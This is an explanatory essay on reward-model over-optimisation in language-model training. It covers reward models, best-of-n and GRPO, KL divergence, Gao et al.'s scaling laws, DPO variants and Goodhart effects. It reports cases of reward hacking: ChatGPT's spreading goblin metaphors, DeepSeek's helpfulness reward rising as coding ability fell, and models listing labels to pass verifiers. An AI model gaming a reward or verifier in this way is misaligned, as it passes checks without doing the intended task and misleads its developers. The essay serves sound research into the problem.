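# Reward-model over-optimisation and whether a learned verifier can stay tied to ground truth

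## Reward models, verifiers and what over-optimisation means

Developers train language models partly by scoring their responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. No program can compute the right score for most of what people want from these models, so developers use a reward model, a second model trained to estimate how good a response is. Reward-model over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising these estimates after the responses have started to get worse. Researchers study why the estimates diverge from the actual quality of the responses, and how much checking against ground truth is needed to keep them accurate.

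A mild case comes from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the habit grew with later releases. OpenAI explained the cause in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. To train that personality, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, but the reward also unintentionally favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, it scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same task without them.

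The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, the only setting where OpenAI applied the reward. Mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's own responses were also reused as examples for later fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI relied on a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's account doesn't show that answers became less useful, so this is weak evidence of harm. It does show the mechanism clearly, because a score meant to measure one quality also favoured mentions of creatures, and training made them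 more frequent.

### Why developers use a learned grader

Almost every score in machine learning stands in for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Such substitutes are hard to avoid because training can produce more responses than any team of people could read carefully. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning models. One of them, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 training steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses.

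A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a response during training. The policy is the model being trained, and can be thought of as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. There are several kinds of verifier, which differ in where their standard of quality comes from.

A reward model gets its standard from comparisons. Someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than putting a number on either. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge picking the first response over the second depends on the two scores like this:

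$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model is normally a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Developers adjust its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of P for the response that won each comparison. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below.

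The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore shifted each of their reward models so that the untrained policy scored zero on average before comparing the models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early OpenAI study of the problem.

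A model can make the choices instead of people. For the helpfulness part of R1's training, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 66,000 comparison pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models. DeepSeek-V3 graded each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and the developers averaged the grades and kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the responses. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset, to limit the reward model's bias towards length. Each of these sensible precautions guards against a bias the developers already knew about.

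Developers can also use an existing language model as a judge, without fitting it first. They give it the prompt and the response, often with a list of criteria, and ask for a grade. The standard of quality comes from the judge's general training and the wording of the request. This method is cheap and flexible, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic preferences.

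An exact checker uses no learned model. For mathematics, R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, the code ran against test cases. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek chose it for reasoning tasks partly because the company had seen learned reward models being exploited in large-scale training.

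*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) counts mathematics and code as the domains with an exact verifier, and describes the verifier nearly everywhere else as a proxy. This slightly overstates how exact verifiers for code are. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, note that a program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. They call a response that passes the verifier but fails the real task an accepted error. Even a verifier with no learned parts can make such errors.

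### Two ways of optimising against a score

The simpler way to optimise against a verifier is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, so all the optimisation comes from selecting among the responses. A larger n means more optimisation.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them, and converts each reward r into an advantage:

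$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also limits how much it can gain from changing the probability of any one response. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) gives the same formula and notes a practical benefit. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, whereas an older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect from the policy.

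If a group of four responses has rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two accepted responses more likely, with equal weight on each, and the two rejected ones less likely.

If the second response was wrong and the verifier passed it by mistake, the correct rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response would have had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The mistake therefore turns a push against the second response into a push towards it. It also cuts the push towards the correct response by about two-fifths, because another response now gets the same reward. If all four responses get the same reward, the differences from the mean are all zero and the group contributes nothing.

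Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \text{average over responses } y \text{ from } \pi \text{ of } \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the trained policy and π_init the starting one. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and one nat if every response the trained policy gives is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was under the starting policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence from n alone, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 4 gives 0.64 nats, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for a similar gain in score, so KL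 divergence is a fair measure of the amount of optimisation only within a single method.

Many training runs subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to this divergence, to keep the policy near a reference model. The reference can change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in the R1-Zero run, the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. A penalty with an updated reference slows the policy's drift from the original model but doesn't limit the total drift.

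### Gold reward, proxy reward and over-optimisation

Measuring how far a score drifts from its target requires two scores. The proxy reward is the one training maximises. The gold reward represents the real target and comes from an exact checker or a stronger model. Gao and colleagues could not afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. That model is "gold" only within the experiment, since a model of that size is itself a rough approximation of human judgement.

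As optimisation against the proxy continues, the gold reward typically rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Over-optimisation is the stage after the gold reward peaks. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, an old observation from monetary economics that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

Reward hacking is behaviour in which a policy earns proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task, whereas over-optimisation refers to a stretch of a curve. Moya and colleagues cite an example from tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards often skip the rule and list the label of each example, and the verifier accepts the list because it checks only whether the labels are correct. The same paper takes its formal definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is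 hackable if one policy has higher expected proxy reward but lower expected true reward than another. This is a property of the pair of rewards, so a proxy can be hackable even if no training run ever reaches the worse policy. Many writers, though, treat reward hacking and over-optimisation as synonyms.

DeepSeek published a chart of this pattern. As it trained a model against the helpfulness reward, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The company interpreted this as reward hacking, and in the last stage of R1's training it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The helpfulness model was never meant to judge programming, so the chart is stronger evidence that the training made the model worse at programming than that the helpfulness score had stopped tracking helpfulness.

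Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does improve by the proxy measure, and the improvement can carry over to new prompts. Because the fault is in the measure itself, the standard defence against overfitting, a held-out set of prompts, won't reveal the problem if the same verifier scores the responses.

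Not every gap between proxy and gold rewards matters. If the proxy equals twice the gold reward plus five, best-of-n picks the same response under either. GRPO's advantages are also identical, because subtracting the mean removes the five and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of two. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues more broadly that a reward model used to choose among responses only has to rank them correctly, so any transformation that preserves their order will do. Wang and colleagues accordingly define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference.

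The argument is sound for picking the best of several samples, but it needs some care in reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 0, 5 and 6, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 100, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 5 in gold reward and 1 in proxy reward, while a policy that gives the worst and best responses equally often averages 3 and 50. Training to the optimum leads to the best response under either reward, so the distortion does no lasting damage if the policy can reach that optimum. If a KL penalty or the policy's own limited ability stops it earlier, the distortion may leave it with a lower gold reward.

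### How much truth reaches the training

Ground-truth coupling here means how often, where and with what weight true outcomes enter the reward or the verifier's own training. It varies between training set-ups and is tightest when an exact check decides the reward for every response, as in R1-Zero's training on mathematics.

In a looser arrangement, the verifier scores every response and an audit establishes whether some of them are correct. Moya and colleagues study a version that audits some of the accepted responses and uses the resulting labels to correct the verifier's effect on the training update.

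Developers can also train a verifier once on true labels and then freeze it. This is the classic arrangement for reward models, and Gao and colleagues used it in their experiments. The labels are comparisons between responses from earlier policies. As the policy changes, its responses become less and less like those, and developers collect no new labels to check whether the scores are still accurate. A single run can combine arrangements. The final stage of R1's training, for example, used exact checks for reasoning problems and frozen reward models for general requests.

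An experimenter can also compute ground-truth scores without using them in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a policy with 4 billion parameters trains against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier separately scores every response. The researchers can see at each step how far the degraded verifiers' scores diverge from the exact ones, but the policy doesn't learn from the exact scores, so they don't tie the training reward to ground truth.

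At the far end, the reward uses no true labels. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* trains models on mathematics problems without an answer key, using the format and length of the response as the reward. This reward can track correctness only through features that correct solutions happen to share, and a wrong solution can have the same format and length.

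## How gold reward rises and then falls under optimisation

By 2022 developers had often seen a learned score improve while the responses got worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues did so with their 6-billion-parameter gold model, which came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on training models to follow instructions. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the winner. The researchers set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They could then use the gold model to score the policy's responses at every stage.

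Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rises smoothly and then falls, but on a single prompt it can change much less regularly. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it ranked a description of a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the potholes above the correct answer, a sponge, so its scores should not be confused with the truth.

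### The distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Their formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from a short calculation. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that the proxy scores below a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the density of u is nuⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n can win and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winning responses:

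$$D_{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\cdot \text{average of } \log u = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n among the winners. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats.

The calculation treats every sample as a different response with its own score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound without this assumption. They give the example of a prompt with two equally likely responses, one of which the proxy prefers. Selection can at most double the preferred response's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 60,000, this bound guarantees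 an error below 0.1 nats only if δ is below about one in 70 billion. Most paragraphs of text are that improbable, but a two-word answer may not be.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that one formula described gold reward under best-of-n and a slightly different one described it under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

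R is the average gold reward, set to zero at the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve then bends downwards.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, gold reward peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples). At 60,000 samples it is still 0.70. Under the formula, it returns to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With constants like these, anyone using best-of-n would see only the start of the decline.

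For reinforcement learning, the slope of gold reward is α − β − β log d, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to 20 nats and a gold reward of 0.90. Gold reward falls to 0.70 by 60 nats and to zero at about 148 nats. Training can keep moving the policy away from its starting point, so reinforcement learning can reach distances that best-of-n can't.

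The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They kept the original formula because it fitted better over the range they cared about.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted later results. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and the curve fitted to that data predicted the gold scores well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from a fit to the early part of each run, but this is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

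"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. This limits the practical use of the result, because developers see the proxy score, not the gold score. Estimating the gold-score coefficients α and β requires gold scores from at least part of the run.

### Why nats from different methods don't compare

In the two examples, gold reward peaks at about 6 nats of divergence for best-of-n and 20 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for a similar effect, so the later peak doesn't make it the safer method. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

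Some of that movement has nothing to do with the reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the same point with the phrase "not all nats are equal". In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

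The two methods look much more alike when the proxy score is the horizontal axis, but reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and later reaches a higher gold peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in β matter a lot because the formula for the peak has β inside an exponential. In the example above, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the peak gold reward by about a fifth. The trends were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

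More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing on held-out pairs, and optimising against them gained little. Larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons to pass the threshold, although the researchers mention that other internal results at OpenAI disagreed. Too few training steps didn't cause the threshold. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and going from one pass over 2,000 comparisons to four reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the threshold, the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for how they depend on data.

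They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. But Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and the one with the highest held-out loss showed no over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. Held-out loss may distinguish good training recipes from bad ones, but it doesn't seem to predict which proxy will withstand optimisation.

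Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less gold reward from optimisation because it started from a higher level. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This was surprising, since a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. With only two sizes compared, the result is weak evidence that stronger policies exploit a verifier no more than weaker ones.

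### The same curve in other settings

These results came from one company's closed models and one source of prompts. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They found similar trends, but with clean labels the decline under best-of-n was hard to see, even though they went up to 12,500 samples per prompt (about 8.4 nats), which took about 700 hours of GPU time for 1,000 prompts. To make the decline visible, they had to mislabel a quarter of the training comparisons. They consider this realistic because human labellers often disagree about that much. The perfectly consistent labels in the original experiment therefore probably make the problem look milder than it would be with human labels.

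The curve doesn't depend on having a separate reward model either. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the fact that, if training maximises reward minus b times the KL divergence, the best possible policy satisfies:

$$r(x,y) = b \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

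The policy's own probabilities therefore define a reward. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of b. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

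Win rates rose and then fell as the allowed divergence grew. In the runs with the loosest limits, the best model appeared after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger verifier, and larger verifiers helped in the earlier experiments.

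The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact equation is much less well established than the rise and fall itself.

More recent work finds the same pattern with other verifiers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains against a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. On medical questions, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, gold reward fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

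In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used the judgments to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of responses. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and they reported quality as Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise wins. One policy, trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with judges that reason first, and 60 with judges that only answer.

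Larger judges again helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. Larger policies, however, peaked earlier under a reasoning judge, at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion one, and near the end of the run for the two smaller ones. Raychev and colleagues measured optimisation in training steps and Gao and colleagues measured it in KL divergence, so their findings don't strictly conflict. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps should still expect the best number to depend on policy size.

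### How far the comparisons limit the gain

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support, which none of these experiments provides. Under this rule, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

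The derivation uses a deliberately simple model. Each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, so p is a crude measure of how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The dataset records the winner in each of M pairs, which are chosen without information about the rewards or which prompt will come up. A base policy picks an admissible response without information about the rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. An informed policy can use the comparisons to pick. Its gain, Δ, is its average gold reward minus μ.

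Two separate arguments limit Δ. The one about divergence starts from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Aouad and colleagues take f to be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the base policy R is just a normal variable, and the logarithm of the average of e^f is t²σ²/2. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives:

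$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d is the square root of the divergence, this minimum is linear in d, like the early part of the best-of-n curve.

The argument about data begins by counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. On average at most 2pM of the responses in the dataset are admissible for the prompt at hand. The policy can't do better than always picking the best of them, or falling back on a gain of zero if they are all below average. Call that ideal gain Z. The value of e^{tZ} is at most 1 plus the sum of e^{t(R − μ)} over the admissible responses in the dataset, and each term in that sum averages e^{t²σ²/2}. The average of e^{tZ} is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)e^{t²σ²/2}.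 Because the exponential function curves upwards, e raised to the average of tZ can't exceed the average of e^{tZ}. Taking logarithms and dividing by t:

$$\Delta \le \text{average of } Z \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits always apply, which leaves:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

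The proof holds however the proxy is trained, so within this model no training method can exceed the ceiling using the same comparisons. The proof also doesn't assume noise-free labels.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the ceiling. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and ranks all the responses. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K admissible responses from that list and chooses the highest-ranked. Choosing the best of e^K uses at most K nats, and for large budgets the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling.

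The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and so raises the ceiling by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). With σ = 1 and p = 1, the full formula gives a ceiling of 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. The improvement is larger if comparisons carry over badly between prompts. With p = 0.01, the ceiling rises by a factor of 1.8, though from a much lower starting value.

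To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, and they fitted a straight line to these peaks against √log M. They got similar results with an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled responses according to their proxy scores.

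With clean labels, the fits have R² values between 0.97 and 0.99, but such high values don't always distinguish √log M from plain log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M gives 0.992 and log M gives 0.990, and a statistical test can't separate them. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, a range so short that each function is nearly a linear function of the other. The tests do favour √log M for the two larger proxies, and clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. With noisy labels, about a third of which differ from the clean ones, R² drops to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. It is safe to conclude that gains grow about as slowly as a logarithm, but the square root is less certain.

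The experiment also adds comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. The slow growth might therefore come from the number of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The model also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but in all four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side.

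The law describes how high gold reward can get, but not what happens after the peak. In the model, gold reward can level off as the divergence budget grows, but it can't fall. This is because the proxy in the proof is the average gold reward of each response given the comparisons, so average proxy reward equals average gold reward for any policy that depends only on those comparisons. A decline requires a proxy that makes worse use of its data, as real reward models do. Fitting only the peaks doesn't test for a decline either, because it discards everything beyond them. Aouad and colleagues plot the gold curves for some of their proxies but don't discuss whether they turn down.

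Their practical advice is to let K grow with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If p is close to 1, the budget is about 7 nats for a thousand comparisons and 14 for a million. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but its results suggest that these numbers are too high. The largest n, 8,192, corresponds to about 8 nats. If the right budget were log M, 8 nats would have been the tighter limit beyond about 3,000 comparisons, and extra comparisons should have stopped helping. Instead, they kept helping up to 300,000. One explanation is that p is around 1% or less. Another is that real proxies behave more like the construction in the proof, where the data limit is log √(2M), or 6.7 nats at 300,000 comparisons. Either would put the right budget several nats below log M, and nobody knows p for a real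 dataset. A developer can use the advice to decide how K should grow as comparisons accumulate, but would still need gold scores to decide where to start.

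## Why selecting on an imperfect score drifts from the target

The fitted curves describe how gold reward rises and falls but don't explain why. A proxy can diverge from its target in several ways, and only some of them would make gold reward fall. Others would make it rise less than the proxy reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four kinds of Goodhart effect:

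- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike those in which people saw the score track the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- Causal: acting on the score breaks its link with the goal. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, the results of one test become a worse guide to the results of another.
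- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the score. In the usual story, a bounty on dead cobras leads people to breed cobras.

Gao and colleagues applied this list to reward models. A causal effect could arise if longer answers are better on average only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy could then lengthen its answers without adding information. They expected causal effects to look much like noise in their experiments, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They attributed the early gap between the proxy and gold curves to noise, and the later downturn mainly to extremal effects.

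### Selecting on noise

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both have normal distributions. Measure each from its average, so that zero means an ordinary response. Among responses with a proxy reward of s, the average gold reward is:

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold gain is half the proxy gain. With variances of 1, the best of 4 responses has an average proxy reward of 1.46 and an average gold reward of 0.73. These averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000, and to about 6.0 and 3.0 for the best of 60,000. Selecting from 1,000 responses with a noiseless verifier would give an average gold reward of 3.24. The noise therefore reduces the achievable gain by about 30%, even though the proxy gain is twice the gold gain.

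More noise lowers the fraction but can't make it negative, so gold reward keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can't produce the downturn they measured.

The result depends on the noise being normal and independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal distributions but drop the independence. If the gold reward has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the expected change in gold reward per point of proxy reward becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This is still positive whenever gold reward varies more than the error, as their theorem assumes, but it can be negative otherwise. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward comes with an expected loss of a quarter of a point of gold reward. Since the relationship is a straight line in either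 case, jointly normal rewards can't produce a rise in expected gold reward followed by a fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, among responses above a threshold, the correlation between proxy and gold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. They call this effect benign because average gold reward keeps growing. So even if a verifier can barely rank the top responses, selection may still be helping.

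For language models, the assumption that scoring errors are independent is doubtful. A reward model that overrates long answers does so consistently, and the policy can learn to write longer answers that score higher.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where proxy reward has such a tail and a finite average under the starting policy. It proves that, for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, some policy within the limit has average proxy reward above that level. If gold reward has a light tail, its largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. Some policies therefore have enormous average proxy reward but almost no gain in gold reward, even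 though they barely diverge from the starting policy.

The proof does not require gold reward and error to be independent. It relies on the fact that, for language models, adding a given token to a text always produces the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction is simple. Take a small probability c/t and move it onto responses that score above t. This adds roughly c or more to the average proxy reward, and costs about:

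$$D_{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.16 nats. With t = 100,000, it does so 0.01% of the time, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0025 nats. If the scores instead follow a standard normal distribution, the same change in policy at t = 1,000 produces a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, and a higher t produces an even larger one.

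Light-tailed errors do much less harm if they are also independent of gold reward. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight b multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(proxy/b). If the proxy is gold reward plus error, this factor is the product of e^(gold/b) and e^(error/b). When error is independent of gold reward, the second factor adds KL divergence but doesn't change the distribution of gold reward, so average gold reward is exactly what a perfect verifier would give at the same b. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, average gold reward grows without limit as b goes to zero, provided gold reward has no upper limit.

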